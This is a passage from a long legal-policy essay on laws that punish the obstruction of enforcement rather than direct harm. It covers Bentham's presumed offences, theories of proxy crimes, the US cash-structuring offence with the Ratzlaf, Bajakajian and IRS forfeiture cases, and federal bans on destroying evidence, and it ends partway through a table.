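# When AI Rules May Punish Obstructing Enforcement Instead of Direct Harm

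## What it means to prohibit the obstruction of enforcement

Most criminal law forbids conduct that harms someone, such as robbing a bank. Filing the serial number off a gun hurts nobody and doesn't make the gun more dangerous. Legislatures forbid it because the number helps police trace the gun to its buyer, and without it a robbery or murder committed with the gun can be harder to solve.

The ban on filing is an obstruction-based rule, which forbids or requires something to keep other wrongs detectable or provable, rather than because the act itself harms anyone. The robbery or murder is the primary wrong, the harmful conduct that the rule should help police find and prosecutors prove. Obstruction-based rules are meant to counter detection avoidance, the legal scholar Chris Sanchirico's term for anything a wrongdoer does to lower the chance of being caught or convicted.

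Obstruction-based rules are old and common. US law requires banks to report large cash transactions and forbids customers to split deposits to avoid the report. It also punishes people who shred documents to keep them from investigators. Several governments have pressed technology companies to keep encrypted messages readable to the police. Legislators now write similar rules for AI, such as bans on realistic computer-made images of child sexual abuse that depict no real child, requirements that AI-generated pictures and video carry a mark of their origin, and bans on removing that mark. All of these rules can reach people who have not committed the primary wrong and do not intend to. Lawyers call such rules over-inclusive, and much of the argument about legitimacy concerns how much a state may burden some people in order to catch others.

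### Four kinds of rule

Obstruction-based rules differ in what they demand, and the demand largely determines how they weigh on innocent people.

- Some forbid the destruction of a trace that already exists, such as a ledger that investigators want or the number on a gun. People comply by leaving something alone, which usually costs them nothing.
- Some impose a duty to create a trace. A bank files a report, a traveller declares cash at the border, a salvage yard logs the cars it buys. The duty falls on everyone in the activity, nearly all of them honest, and they pay in paperwork and lost privacy.
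- Some impose a duty to keep things open to inspection. If a messaging company has to build in a way for police to read encrypted messages, no new record comes into being, but every message stays within reach of a warrant. The cost is a weaker lock for all the company's users, since an opening made for the police may also admit thieves.
- Some forbid a lawful thing because it resembles an unlawful one. When a synthetic image looks exactly like a photograph of a real crime, the owner of the photograph can say that it is synthetic, and the prosecutor may be unable to prove otherwise. A ban on both takes away the excuse, along with a whole class of material that would otherwise be lawful.

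When a legislature requires people to create a trace, it usually also bans evading that requirement, since people may stay under a reporting threshold or remove a compulsory label. This ban is two steps removed from the primary wrong, because the evasion prevents or removes a record that would only sometimes have exposed a crime.

### Bentham's presumed offences

The English philosopher Jeremy Bentham wrote about offences of this sort in his *Principles of the Penal Code*, around 1789. He sorted "accessory" offences, which make sense only in relation to some principal offence, into four classes. One class was attempts and preparations. Another was conduct that suggested a propensity to crime, such as gambling and idleness in a poor man. A third was innocent acts that might contribute to harm by accident, such as selling poison. The last class, which he called presumed or evidentiary offences,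 was acts that the law treats as proof that the same person has committed, or means to commit, another offence.

His examples came from the English law of his day. A mother who concealed the birth of an illegitimate child committed a felony, because the concealment suggested that she had killed the child or meant to. Men who met armed and in disguise committed an offence because they presumably planned to resist customs officers. The law also punished people who held stolen goods and could not account for them, and people who erased the marks on shipwrecked property.

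According to *Proxy Crimes* (Bystranowski and Mungan, 2021), Bentham thought that certain suspicious acts were good enough evidence to convict for the principal offence, but that Parliament made them separate crimes because it feared lenient juries would refuse to draw the inference. A legislature that trusted its courts would have listed these acts as presumptions under infanticide or theft. Bentham therefore disliked such "presumed offences" but, according to *Bentham on Presumed Offences* (Schauer, 2011), grudgingly accepted their value given the defects of procedure and of the judiciary.

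Bentham's list mixes two reasons for punishing an act, that it signals a wrong and that it hides one. Both apply to concealing a birth, since without a body a court may never learn whether the child was born alive. *Regulation by generalization* (Schauer and Zeckhauser, 2007) describes a twentieth-century New York law about magazines. Publishers gave shops full credit for unsold copies if the shops returned the covers and promised to destroy the rest. Dishonest shopkeepers returned the covers and sold the magazines, so New York made it a crime to sell a magazine without its cover. This law punished only a signal of fraud, because a missing cover hides nothing, whereas a ban on filing down serial numbers prevents the loss of evidence. New York's highest court struck down the magazine law in 1961 because it presumed corruption without requiring anyone to prove it.

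An obstruction-based rule can have a reason to apply to honest people that a pure presumed offence lacks, provided that the prohibited act weakens detection. An honest seller of a coverless magazine does not make thieves harder to catch, but an honest gun owner who grinds off a serial number for cosmetic reasons may make a crime harder to trace if the gun later passes to a criminal.

### Proxy crimes

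Bystranowski and Mungan use the modern term "proxy crime" for an offence that punishes conduct only as a way to reach other, harmful conduct. On their definition, the punished conduct is not wrongful in itself, and society has no inherent reason to deter it. They contrast drunk driving, which creates danger on average even if no further crime follows, with possessing burglar's tools, which creates none until somebody commits a burglary with them. Both laws are over-inclusive (some drivers above the alcohol limit drive safely, for example), but only the tools offence is a proxy crime on this account.

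They sort proxy crimes into three types. In one, the forbidden conduct comes before the primary wrong and makes it easier. Possessing burglar's tools is the standard example, and possessing a large amount of a drug is another. In Florida, anyone with more than 28 grams of cocaine counts as a trafficker. Punishing this early conduct lets police intervene before the burglary or the sale.

Another type of rule prohibits conduct that comes after the primary wrong and either makes the proceeds more useful or lowers the chance of detection. For example, a smuggler might carry more than $10,000 across the US border without declaring it, a corrupt official might file a false statement of assets, or a company that has dumped pollutants might fail to keep the records that would show it. Most obstruction-based rules are of this type.

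The remaining type of offence is the primary wrong without the element that is hard to prove. Bribery requires a quid pro quo, a favour given in return for the money, and people who make such bargains seldom record them. US law therefore also forbids officials to accept certain gifts, without requiring prosecutors to prove a favour. The danger is that the missing element may be the one that made the conduct wrong. Bans on look-alikes fit this description. If a statute against abuse images drops the requirement that the child be real, prosecutors no longer have to prove the hardest element, but the statute also covers images with no direct victim.

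### Harm prevented and conduct chilled

Whether a proxy crime does more good than harm depends, for Bystranowski and Mungan, on a trade-off between the harm it prevents and the innocent conduct it chills, meaning the harmless things people stop doing for fear of punishment. They set this out in a small economic model. Let γ be the share of the population who are potential offenders, and s the severity of the penalty for the proxy crime. H(s) is the average harm that potential offenders would do at that penalty if nobody stopped them first, and p is the added chance that police do stop them. The gain from the proxy crime is the old level of harm minus what remains:

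γ[H(0) − (1 − p)H(s)]

The loss is (1 − γ)B(s) + C, where B(s) is the value the average innocent person gives up because of the rule, and C is the burden of enforcement and punishment, including what convicted people suffer. The proxy crime is worth having if some penalty makes the gain larger than the loss.

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that one person in twenty is a potential offender, that the rule lowers the average harm each of them causes from 100 to 70, and that it gives police no extra power to step in early. The gain is 0.05 × 30, or 1.5 per head. Because the other nineteen are innocent, a loss of only 1.6 to each of them comes to 1.52 per head, which exceeds the gain even before counting the cost of trials.

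In the model, obstruction-based rules are weak when they target conduct that comes after the wrong, because the harm has already happened and p is close to zero. A proxy crime that lets police stop many primary wrongs in advance can be justified by that benefit even with token penalties. A ban on destroying evidence must instead be justified mainly by deterrence, which requires potential offenders to expect that they can no longer hide what they do. If they can hide it another way, H(s) hardly falls and honest people still lose B(s).

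Border declarations do well on this test. Many honest people carry large sums abroad, but the rule only requires each of them to fill in a form, and customs officers are already at the airport. For burglar's tools, the result depends on how the law is drafted. A ban on every tool useful for a break-in would let police stop many burglars, but it would also burden every plumber. If the ban covered only tools that criminals alone carry, plumbers would be unaffected, but police could not use it against a burglar with an ordinary screwdriver. Bystranowski and Mungan treat the actual values of B and H as open empirical questions, and legislatures probably rarely know them.

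### Letting the accused prove innocence

To keep most of the benefit while deterring fewer innocent acts, Bystranowski and Mungan propose an affirmative defence, which the accused must raise and support with evidence. Once the prosecutor proves the proxy conduct, the accused can escape conviction by showing that the feature that would have made the act harmful was absent. For example, an official charged with taking a gift would show that they did no favour in return.

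Under an ordinary bribery law, the official goes free if neither side can produce evidence about a favour. Under the gift offence with a defence attached, the official is convicted in that situation. This shifts the duty of finding evidence to the person who can find it most easily. The legislature can adjust how much the accused must show, from raising a reasonable doubt, to showing that innocence is more likely than not, to proving it beyond reasonable doubt. Bystranowski and Mungan argue that even the strictest of these standards is better than no defence, since a few innocent people would meet it and guilty people hardly ever would.

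They make an exception for cases in which innocent people are unlikely to have evidence, and that exception seems to cover many cases under obstruction-based rules. An official who received a gift can at least show that it arrived on a birthday, but someone who deleted old files to free up space, or cropped a label out of a picture because it looked ugly, will seldom have a record of the reason.

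Shifting the burden of proof to the accused has a long and disputed history. *The Presumption of Guilt and the English Law of Theft, 1750–1850* (2010) opens with a complaint that many English statutory offences require the accused to prove innocence, even though lawyers say the burden rests on the prosecution. US courts have been inconsistent. In *Tot v. United States* (1943), the Supreme Court required a "rational connection" between the fact that the prosecutor proves and the fact that the law presumes from it. In 1956 a federal appeals court applied that test in the case of a man who had a sledgehammer, an axe and a hacksaw in his car boot. He could avoid conviction only by accounting for the tools satisfactorily, and the court found the statute unconstitutional because such tools have many honest uses. In *Patterson v. New York* (1977), by contrast, the Supreme Court allowed a state to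 put the burden on the accused so long as the matter is formally a defence and not an element of the crime. Careful drafting may therefore help an affirmative defence survive a court challenge, but it does not by itself make the defence fair.

### Objections and replies

The economic model treats the conviction of an innocent person as one harm to weigh against others. Retributivists, who hold that the state may punish people only for wrongs they have done and only as much as they deserve, reject this. Bystranowski (2017), in *Retributivism, Consequentialism, and the Risk of Punishing the Innocent*, traces the dispute to the standard of proof. Consequentialists set the standard wherever it produces the best overall results, and a proxy crime is one way of lowering it. Many retributivists judge each trial separately and hold that no court may condemn a defendant while it has a real doubt about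 that person's guilt.

Michael Moore, a philosopher of criminal law, put the complaint most sharply, as a dilemma that Bystranowski and Mungan restate. If the proxy conduct makes it practically certain that the accused committed the primary wrong, the prosecutor can charge the primary wrong and does not need the proxy crime. If it leaves a reasonable doubt, the proxy crime lets the state punish somebody whose guilt it has not proved. Moore adds that if the standard of proof is too high, the legislature should lower it openly in the rules of procedure.

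Another philosopher, Douglas Husak, objects to convicting people for what their conduct indicates. His *Overcriminalization* (2008) also condemns officials' growing discretion to use vague and obscure offences against people they have singled out for other reasons, often for belonging to an unpopular minority. However, he does not oppose every use of the idea. His later article, *Drug Proscriptions as Proxy Crimes* (2017), argues that the most promising way to defend drug offences is to treat them as proxies for more serious crimes.

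Larry Alexander and Kimberly Kessler Ferzan, in *Reflections on Crime and Culpability* (2018), argue that proxy crimes produce a mismatch between punishment and blame. Such crimes also punish people who did not know the rule existed, which is less of a problem with murder or theft, and they allow several punishments for a single act. Alexander and Ferzan do not accept the defence that proxy crimes are preventive measures comparable to walls and speed bumps. The comparison omits the blame that comes with a conviction, since a speed bump slows everyone without blaming anyone.

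A conviction for a proxy crime also makes the public record less clear. When a court sentences a suspected money launderer for failing to file a form, nobody can tell from the verdict whether the sentence punishes the missing form or the suspected laundering. In *United States v. Bajakajian* (1998), a traveller had deliberately failed to declare $357,144, and the government wanted to keep all of it. The US Supreme Court would not infer a worse crime from his failure to declare the money, and held the forfeiture excessive. Courts have little to guide them in such cases. Lee (2021), in *Mala Prohibita and Proportionality*, asks how anyone should measure a proportionate punishment for an act like advising investors without a licence, which, unlike murder, is wrong because a statute forbids it and not in itself.

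Schauer and Zeckhauser reply most directly, denying that presumed offences are special because nearly all rules rest on probabilities. A speed limit applies to some drivers who would be safe above it, and courts convict some innocent defendants even when they require proof beyond reasonable doubt. They compare Florida, where possessing more than 28 grams of cocaine makes a person a trafficker by definition, with Illinois, where the prosecutor must prove an intent to sell but the jury may infer it from the quantity. Someone who hoards cocaine with no intent to sell is in as much danger in Illinois as in Florida, and Florida at least writes the inference into the statute. Schauer and Zeckhauser also think the state has not unfairly surprised anyone, because people who break such a rule usually know they are breaking it.

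Schauer and Zeckhauser admit that a presumed offence adds a second chance of error. Suppose that proof at trial is 99% reliable and that 99% of people who do the forbidden act are also doing something wrong. Then about 2% of convictions are of people who did nothing wrong apart from breaking the rule, compared with 1% for an ordinary crime. They regard the difference as one of degree, which is true on their assumed numbers. But if only one in ten people who strip a label from an image is hiding a wrong, nine in ten convictions are of people who did nothing else wrong, however reliable the proof that they stripped it. The argument therefore defeats a blanket objection to presumed offences, but whether a particular one is justified depends on what share of the people who commit it are also doing something wrong.

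Retributivists face a further difficulty. Bystranowski discusses an economic model in which raising the standard of proof can increase the number of wrongful convictions. A higher standard protects each defendant at trial, but it may also make more innocent people feel safe enough to do things that look suspicious, so more of them are tried. He presents this as a theoretical possibility.

Two other replies do not depend on probabilities. One is that concealment can be wrong in itself. A bookkeeper who burns a ledger to protect an embezzler wrongs the people who lost their money, and perhaps also an innocent colleague whom the ledger would have cleared. Moore's dilemma does not apply to a charge of concealment, because the prosecutor proves the same wrong that the court punishes. This reply is strong, but it depends on the bookkeeper's purpose, so it gives no reason to punish a clerk who burned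 the same ledger in a routine clear-out.

The other reply is that everyone benefits from enforceable law and so everyone owes something towards it, even if that only means completing a form or leaving a serial number in place. Political philosophers call this the principle of fair play. It supports light, evenly shared burdens much better than heavy or uneven ones. For example, a witness who strips the origin data from a video of police violence to stay anonymous would bear far more than a fair share of the burden by leaving it in. A duty to contribute also does not by itself show that prison is the right response when someone fails to contribute.

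### Intent requirements and constitutional scrutiny

The case for punishing concealment relies on the concealer's purpose, so the intent requirement, the state of mind that the prosecution must prove, is especially important. American criminal statutes commonly distinguish acting with a purpose, acting with knowledge, and acting recklessly, which means disregarding a known risk; some minor offences require no guilty state of mind. It also matters which purpose the statute requires. Arkansas still makes it a felony to hide the corpse of a newborn with the purpose of concealing the birth. A frightened woman who hides her stillborn child has that purpose, even though she is not hiding a crime, and she would not be guilty under a statute that required a purpose to hide a crime. Courts sometimes intervene when a statute makes no exception for such people. As Schauer and Zeckhauser recount, an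 Illinois court in 2000 threw out a salvage-yard operator's conviction for bad record-keeping, because the legislature had aimed at dealers in stolen cars and gave a merely careless operator no chance to show that he was not one.

Courts use levels of scrutiny to decide whether a rule exceeds the limits set by the US Constitution. Under rational-basis review, the usual test for economic regulation, a rule survives if it is reasonably related to a legitimate aim. Intermediate scrutiny, which courts apply to many rules that burden speech regardless of its content, requires an important aim and a reasonably close fit. Strict scrutiny generally applies to rules that single out speech for what it expresses. It requires a compelling aim and the least restrictive means, and most rules fail. A rule about bank deposits is therefore easier to defend in court than a rule about images, even when the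 two have the same purpose.

### Six questions for any obstruction-based rule

1. How grave is the primary wrong? The sexual abuse of a child can justify burdens on innocent people that an unpaid tax bill cannot.
2. Must the prosecution prove a purpose to conceal, and if so, to conceal a crime or only to avoid a record?
3. How many innocent acts does the rule catch? The relevant figure is the share of harmless people among those who do the forbidden thing, along with the number who give it up out of caution.
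4. Does the rule preserve detection in practice? Offenders may have other ways to hide, and a record that no investigator reads protects nobody.
5. Who bears the cost? A bank can spread the expense of compliance over millions of customers, while a single dissident or small trader may carry a burden alone.
6. Would a narrower rule do? A legislature might add a proof of purpose, allow an affirmative defence, exempt particular uses or replace prison with a fine, and still keep most of the evidence it wants.

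## Splitting cash deposits to avoid bank reports

US law requires banks to report large cash transactions to the government and forbids customers from splitting them into smaller ones to prevent the report. This splitting, called structuring, has been a federal crime since 1986. The basic offence carries a maximum sentence of five years in prison, and customers can be guilty of it even if they earned the money lawfully.

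### How the reports work

Congress passed the Bank Secrecy Act in 1970 because criminals were using banks more. The Act did not set a reporting threshold. The Treasury set it at $10,000 in 1972 and has never changed it.

*Currency Transaction Reports* (2024), a study by Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), explains how banks report large cash transactions. When someone deposits or withdraws more than $10,000 in cash in a day, the bank checks their identity and sends a currency transaction report, with their name, address and taxpayer number, to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the Treasury. Casinos and money transfer shops must do the same. If the bank knows that one person is behind several smaller transactions in a day, it adds them together. Police and tax investigators can search the resulting database, which lists customers whether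 or not anyone suspects them of anything.

Banks also file suspicious activity reports when a transaction looks criminal, and a run of deposits just under $10,000 counts as suspicious. A customer who splits deposits may therefore avoid the routine report but trigger a more damaging one, which the bank is not allowed to tell the customer about.

Bankers, depositors and the American Civil Liberties Union soon challenged the Act. In *California Bankers Association v. Shultz* (1974), the Supreme Court upheld it six to three. The majority held that the reporting rule did not subject banks to an unreasonable search, since a bank is a party to the transactions it reports. The Court did not decide whether the rule violated customers' rights, because none of the depositors had claimed to make cash transactions above $10,000. Justice Lewis Powell voted with the majority but wrote that a significant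 extension of the reporting rules would raise difficult constitutional questions, because financial dealings reveal much about a person's activities and beliefs.

Inflation has since brought more transactions under the rules without a vote to extend them. GAO calculates that an inflation-adjusted threshold would have been about $72,880 in 2023 and would have reduced the number of reports by at least 90% in every year since 2014.

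### How purpose makes a deposit criminal

For its first sixteen years, the Act did not ban deliberately staying below the threshold. Prosecutors charged some customers under general laws against concealing facts from the government, but appeals courts disagreed about whether those laws applied. Congress ended the disagreement in 1986 with section 5324 of title 31 of the U.S. Code, *Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited*. The section covers anyone who splits a transaction "for the purpose of evading" the reporting requirements.

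Suppose three restaurant owners each have $19,000 in cash after a holiday weekend, and each deposits $9,500 on Monday and $9,500 on Tuesday. Ana splits her deposit because she is nervous about carrying so much money. Ben has paid all his taxes but does not want a report about him in a government database. Carla is hiding a drug dealer's profits. Ana has committed no crime, while Ben and Carla have both committed structuring.

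The statute does treat Ben and Carla differently at sentencing. According to FindLaw's *Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited*, the maximum prison sentence rises from five years to ten if the customer was breaking another federal law at the same time, or if the structuring was part of a pattern of illegal activity involving more than $100,000 in a year.

The bank's records look identical for all three owners, so prosecutors have to infer each owner's purpose from other evidence, such as a customer asking a teller what the reporting limit is. The offence is also unusual because Ben had no duty to report anything. The Treasury could have required customers to file reports, but it imposed that duty only on banks. Ben's crime is splitting his deposits so that his bank doesn't have to report them.

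### Ratzlaf's cashier's cheques

On 20 October 1988, Waldemar Ratzlaf ran up a $160,000 debt playing blackjack at a Nevada casino, which gave him a week to pay. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's opinion in *Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994), he came back with $100,000 in cash and said he wanted no written report. An official explained that the casino had to report cash payments above $10,000 but could accept a cashier's cheque (one drawn on a bank's own funds) for the whole debt without reporting it. The casino lent him a limousine and sent an employee with him to the local banks.

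The banks had to report large cash payments too, so Ratzlaf went from bank to bank buying cheques for $9,500. At some banks, he and his wife tried to buy one each, but cancelled when staff told them this would require a report. He paid off $76,000 this way. A few weeks later, he gave three other people cash to buy more cheques.

A jury convicted Ratzlaf. His appeal depended on the meaning of "willfully", a word the penalty clause then contained. The government argued that intending to evade the report was enough. Ratzlaf argued that prosecutors also had to prove he knew that splitting the money was illegal, and five of the nine justices agreed.

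Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg's majority opinion relied partly on the wording of Section 5324, which already required a purpose to evade, so "willfully" would be redundant unless it added something. She also rejected the government's claim that nobody structures innocently. She wrote that some "bad men" did it to hide drug money or tax evasion, but that structuring was "not inevitably nefarious". She described a small-business owner who takes $9,500 to the bank twice a week, instead of a larger sum once, to reduce the risk of a tax audit. The government's lawyer had conceded at the hearing that this owner could be prosecuted. Other people might fear that the reports would attract burglars, or want to hide their wealth from a former spouse.

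Ginsburg added that Americans often lawfully avoid official thresholds. In 1873 the Court found no fraud in paying a $20 debt with two $10 cheques to avoid a two-cent stamp duty. In the 1990s, many taxpayers gave a relative $10,000 on 31 December and another $10,000 the next day, because gifts totalling more than $10,000 in one year had to be reported.

Justice Harry Blackmun, writing for the four dissenters, thought these comparisons overlooked the statute's purpose. He argued that legislators expect people to plan around the many thresholds in tax law, but that evading a cash report deprives the government of information the rule exists solely to provide. A structurer also could not claim surprise, because anyone who evades a reporting rule must know that it exists. Blackmun predicted that prosecutors would rarely be able to prove a defendant knew structuring was illegal, which would reopen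 the loophole Congress had closed in 1986. The majority replied that juries could infer such knowledge from a defendant's conduct.

Blackmun's argument about surprise is weaker than it looks, because a customer can learn about the $10,000 report from a sign at the counter without learning that splitting deposits to avoid it is a crime. In 1988 the Treasury proposed requiring banks to warn cash customers about the structuring ban, but it withdrew the proposal a year later.

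Congress sided with Blackmun within months. In September 1994 it added a separate penalty clause for structuring, which applies to "whoever violates this section" and omits the word "willfully". The change made the conduct in all of Ginsburg's examples a felony. Prosecutors must still prove that the defendant knew about the bank's duty to report and meant to evade it, but they no longer have to prove that the defendant knew structuring was illegal.

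### Forfeiting lawful cash

The government can also take the money itself. The Supreme Court considered how much it may take in *United States v. Bajakajian* (1998), a case about the related duty to declare more than $10,000 at the border. In 1994, customs inspectors at Los Angeles airport told Hosep Bajakajian about this duty, and he said that he and his wife had $15,000 between them. A search found $357,144. He pleaded guilty to failing to report it. The trial judge found that the money was lawful and that he was taking it abroad to repay a lawful debt. The judge attributed his lie to a distrust of government that he had learned growing up in the Armenian minority in Syria.

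The forfeiture statute required Bajakajian to lose all the money. The judge thought that excessive and ordered him to forfeit $15,000, pay a $5,000 fine and serve three years' probation. The Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that taking the full sum would violate the constitutional ban on excessive fines because it would be grossly disproportional to the offence. Bajakajian was not a launderer, drug trafficker or tax evader, the people Congress had mainly aimed the law at. If inspectors had missed the money, the only harm to the government would have been not knowing that the money had left the country.

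Justice Anthony Kennedy argued in dissent that the ruling would please money launderers, who could now hire convincing liars to carry their cash and expect to lose less than 5% of it if the couriers were caught. This is a real difficulty because the ruling depends on the judge's finding that the money was clean, and the declaration is meant to help officials discover whether it is. In 2001 Congress responded by making it a separate crime to conceal more than $10,000 in order to carry it across the border undeclared.

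### Seizures from small businesses

Bajakajian at least had a trial judge who heard his explanation. In structuring cases, the law also allows civil forfeiture, a lawsuit against the money that requires no conviction. Officials could get a seizure warrant by showing probable cause, and the owner then had to contest the forfeiture or negotiate. According to Tax Controversy 360's *Taxpayer Advocate Questions IRS CID's Narrow Reading*, from 2012 to 2014 criminal investigators at the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax agency, had a policy of pursuing such forfeitures even when all the money was lawful.

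In January 2013 the IRS took more than $35,000 from the bank account of a family grocery in Fraser, Michigan. The owners, Terry Dehko and his daughter, had an insurance policy that covered cash losses only up to $10,000, so they deposited their cash before it exceeded that amount. If that was their reason, they were not structuring, because they were not trying to avoid a report. The government returned the money after the Institute for Justice, a libertarian law firm, took up their case. According to Reason, press coverage and several of the firm's lawsuits prompted an official investigation.

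*Criminal Investigation Enforced Structuring Laws Primarily Against Legal Source Funds* (2017), an audit by the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration, who oversees the IRS, examined a sample of about 280 structuring investigations in which the IRS had seized money. The money came from a lawful source in 252 of them, and 210 of those involved cash businesses such as shops, restaurants and petrol stations, according to Techdirt's *Investigation Finds IRS Seized Millions Of Dollars From Innocent Individuals*. The lawful share was 91%, according to the tax lawyer Robert Wood's article *91% Of IRS Seizures For 'Structuring' Involve Lawful Taxpayers* (2017).

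The auditors' stricter measure counted only cases in which the money was lawful and the IRS had identified no tax violation. ABA Banking Journal's *Watchdog* (2017) reports 231 such cases, or 83%, with $17.3 million taken. The audit also found that investigators had failed to tell some owners of their rights and had bargained improperly to settle civil cases.

The 83% covers only people whose money the IRS took, so it doesn't measure how many of all structurers are honest. An agency that could prove drug dealing would often bring a more serious case, which would leave an unusually high share of clean money in the cases that involved only structuring. Some owners may also have owed tax that nobody identified. Even so, the audit is strong evidence that investigators in this programme used a power meant for catching launderers mostly against shopkeepers.

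Richard Weber, then head of IRS criminal investigation, replied that his agents had never broken the law, because the Bank Secrecy Act does not distinguish between legal and illegal sources of money. His letter, in Accounting Today's *IRS seized funds from lawful activity when pursuing anti-structuring cases*, also said that in October 2014 the agency had stopped seeking forfeiture solely for structuring lawful money. Weber was right about the statute, so the problem was one for Congress to fix. The auditors found that agents had mishandled some cases even after the policy changed.

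The Taxpayer First Act of 2019 lets the IRS seize money for structuring only if the money came from an illegal source or the owner split the deposits to conceal a crime other than structuring. The IRS must notify owners within 30 days, and they can ask for a prompt court hearing. These limits apply only to the IRS. The Justice Department adopted similar limits in 2015, but as an internal policy that it can change without Congress's approval. Splitting deposits of legally earned money to avoid bank reports is still a crime.

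### Is it wrong to avoid a report about clean money?

Schauer and Zeckhauser defended offences of this type by assuming that nearly everyone who commits them is also doing something else wrong. That assumption is hard to apply to structuring, because in the cases the audit sampled, at most about one owner in six had an illegal source of funds or a known tax violation. Deliberately avoiding a report is evidence that a person has something to hide, but Ginsburg's examples show that the person may only be hiding savings.

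The government's best reply, which does not depend on suspicion, is that reports work only if nobody may opt out. If people with clean money could split it freely, launderers would claim their money was clean too. Prosecutors would then have to prove where the money came from, which the reports are supposed to help them find out.

Letting customers split deposits freely would also weaken a separate source of leads. Officials at most of the police agencies GAO interviewed said criminals know about the $10,000 threshold and change their behaviour to avoid it, and many said doing so makes them easier to notice. Banks reported more than 900,000 instances of suspected structuring a year from 2019 to 2023. If honest customers routinely split deposits, those reports would be a weaker sign of crime.

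This argument supports a light duty on everyone. An honest customer who deposits $19,000 at once has to show identification while the bank completes a form. By the principle of fair play, Ben owes that much to a system that protects him too. Avoiding it is wrong, but only slightly, because it deprives investigators of one record among millions. The argument for universal reporting does not justify imprisoning him or taking the money, when a modest fine would also discourage honest customers from splitting deposits.

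The claim that nobody may opt out has another weakness. An owner who pays staff and small suppliers in cash, so that less of it reaches the bank, also keeps information from the government but generally commits no structuring offence. The law tolerates many such gaps. It punishes Ben because he deliberately used one at a bank. That is a reason to blame him a little, but he harms detection no more than people do in the lawful cases.

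### The six questions applied to structuring

The primary wrongs range from hiding a shop's takings to laundering money for drug cartels. FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) links bank reports of both kinds to 47.6% of the FBI's active cases in its programme on organised drug crime, 27.4% of those on public corruption and 15.1% of those on international terrorism. These crimes are serious enough to justify some burden on honest people. But the structuring offence requires only a purpose to avoid a record, so a conviction does not establish that the defendant was connected to any of these crimes.

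It is hard to say how many innocent people the offence catches. Banks filed 21.5 million currency transaction reports in the 2025 fiscal year, up from 20.5 million the year before, and most describe lawful business. These customers lost some privacy but broke no rule. Nobody knows how many of the people whom banks flag for structuring have money from lawful sources, or how many others put up with inconvenient banking habits for fear that investigators will wrongly suspect them.

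The evidence is mixed on whether the reports help detection. The IRS's *Bank Secrecy Act (BSA) Metrics FY25* (2026) shows that 66.8% of the criminal investigations the agency opened in fiscal year 2025 had a main subject who appeared in a currency transaction report. But anyone who runs a cash business is likely to appear in one, guilty or not, so the share of investigations that began with a report is a better measure. Filings under the Bank Secrecy Act started 11.7% of investigations. Of those, 9.2% began with a currency transaction report (about 1% of all investigations), and nearly all the rest began with a suspicious activity report.

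GAO found that in 2023 law enforcement agencies opened fewer than 3% of the currency transaction reports filed over the previous ten years. Unopened reports can still be useful, because investigators search the whole collection for a suspect's name and benefit from having a complete set. In GAO's survey, 91% of agencies called the reports important to their investigations or prosecutions, but 64% said they could have worked about as efficiently with suspicious activity reports that did not concern structuring. The routine reports help investigators build cases they have already opened, but suspicious activity reports could apparently provide much of the same help.

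Banks bear most of the direct cost. In a June 2026 letter summarised by the law firm Orrick (2026), members of Congress put the financial sector's cost of complying with the whole Act at $59 billion a year. Among customers, the burden falls mostly on small firms that take cash. Banks may exempt companies listed on the main stock exchanges from the routine reports, but only about 6,000 companies are listed there, while nearly 11 million business customers were named in the reports for 2023. Smaller firms can qualify under stricter conditions, but bankers told GAO that the paperwork for an exemption often costs more than filing the reports.

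Exempting more businesses is therefore an obvious way to narrow the reporting system. Investigators looked at reports on grocers, restaurants and petrol stations less often than average, and officials from three federal agencies, including IRS criminal investigators, told GAO they would support exempting more low-risk cash businesses.

Raising the threshold would go further. The U.S. Senate's *STREAMLINE Act* (2025), introduced in October 2025, would set it at $30,000, and a House committee sent a separate bill on the thresholds, *H.R. 1799* (2025), to the full House in March 2026. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told lawmakers in September 2026 that his department was working on an increase that would account for how long a bank had known its customer, according to PYMNTS's *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers* (2026). IRS investigators are defending the current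 threshold, and an IRS press release (2026) reported that in nearly half of the investigations the agency opened in 2025, the main subject had a report below $20,000. A $30,000 threshold would eliminate those reports, though the statistic doesn't show how many of the investigations needed them.

Near the Mexican border, FinCEN has lowered the reporting threshold, requiring certain money services businesses in Texas and New Mexico to report cash transactions of $1,000 or more, according to *FinCEN Expands Reporting Rules for $1,000 Cash Transactions* (Blankenship, 2026). Section 5324 also covers evasion of such special orders. A worker who sends $1,800 home in two payments of $900 to avoid being reported can therefore commit the same felony as Ratzlaf, over a sum that Congress was unlikely to have had in mind in 1986.

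Congress could also keep the reports as they are and narrow the offence. The 2019 Act lets the IRS seize split deposits only if the cash came from an illegal source or was split to hide another crime, and Congress could apply the same test to prosecutions. Ben would then face no criminal liability, though he might pay a civil fine. Prosecutors would object that they often cannot prove where cash came from. An affirmative defence, which would require the defendant to prove that the money was clean, would partly meet that objection. A shopkeeper, unlike many people accused under obstruction-based rules, usually has till receipts and tax returns to show this. But launderers buy restaurants and car washes to produce such records, so some of them would escape conviction too.

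## Destroying and falsifying evidence

The ban on destroying or falsifying evidence is the most widely accepted obstruction-based rule. It barely burdens honest people and applies only to those who mean to obstruct. False evidence can also do direct harm. Sanchirico (2006), in *Detection Avoidance*, cites a study of more than 340 exonerations in the United States, which found that perjury was the leading known cause of wrongful murder convictions.

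Many people also think cover-ups are wrong in themselves. The criminal law scholar Stuart Green tries to explain such moral views in *Uncovering the Cover-up Crimes* (2005). One plausible explanation is that a forger lies, and someone who shreds evidence takes a decision away from the court entitled to make it. Another is that a cover-up is a new choice, often made more calmly than the original wrong. This intuition is weaker when people hide only their own wrongs. Few people expect a thief to hand over the evidence, and a panicked attempt to stay out of prison seems less wicked than framing a colleague.

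It is harder to agree on which ways of keeping evidence from investigators the ban should cover. A company might shred a damaging memo after hearing of an investigation, delete all its memos every ninety days, or tell its managers not to write memos. In all three cases investigators end up without the memo, but usually only the shredding is a crime.

### What the two main statutes forbid

The main federal criminal bans are sections 1512(c) and 1519 of Title 18 of the U.S. Code. Congress enacted both in July 2002 as part of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, after the energy company Enron collapsed in an accounting scandal and its auditor, Arthur Andersen, destroyed Enron-related documents.

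| | Section 1512(c) | Section 1519 |
|---|---|---|
| Acts | Altering, destroying, mutilating or concealing a record, document or other object; "otherwise" obstructing an official proceeding | Altering, destroying, mutilating, concealing, covering up or falsifying a record, document or "tangible object", or making a false entry in one |
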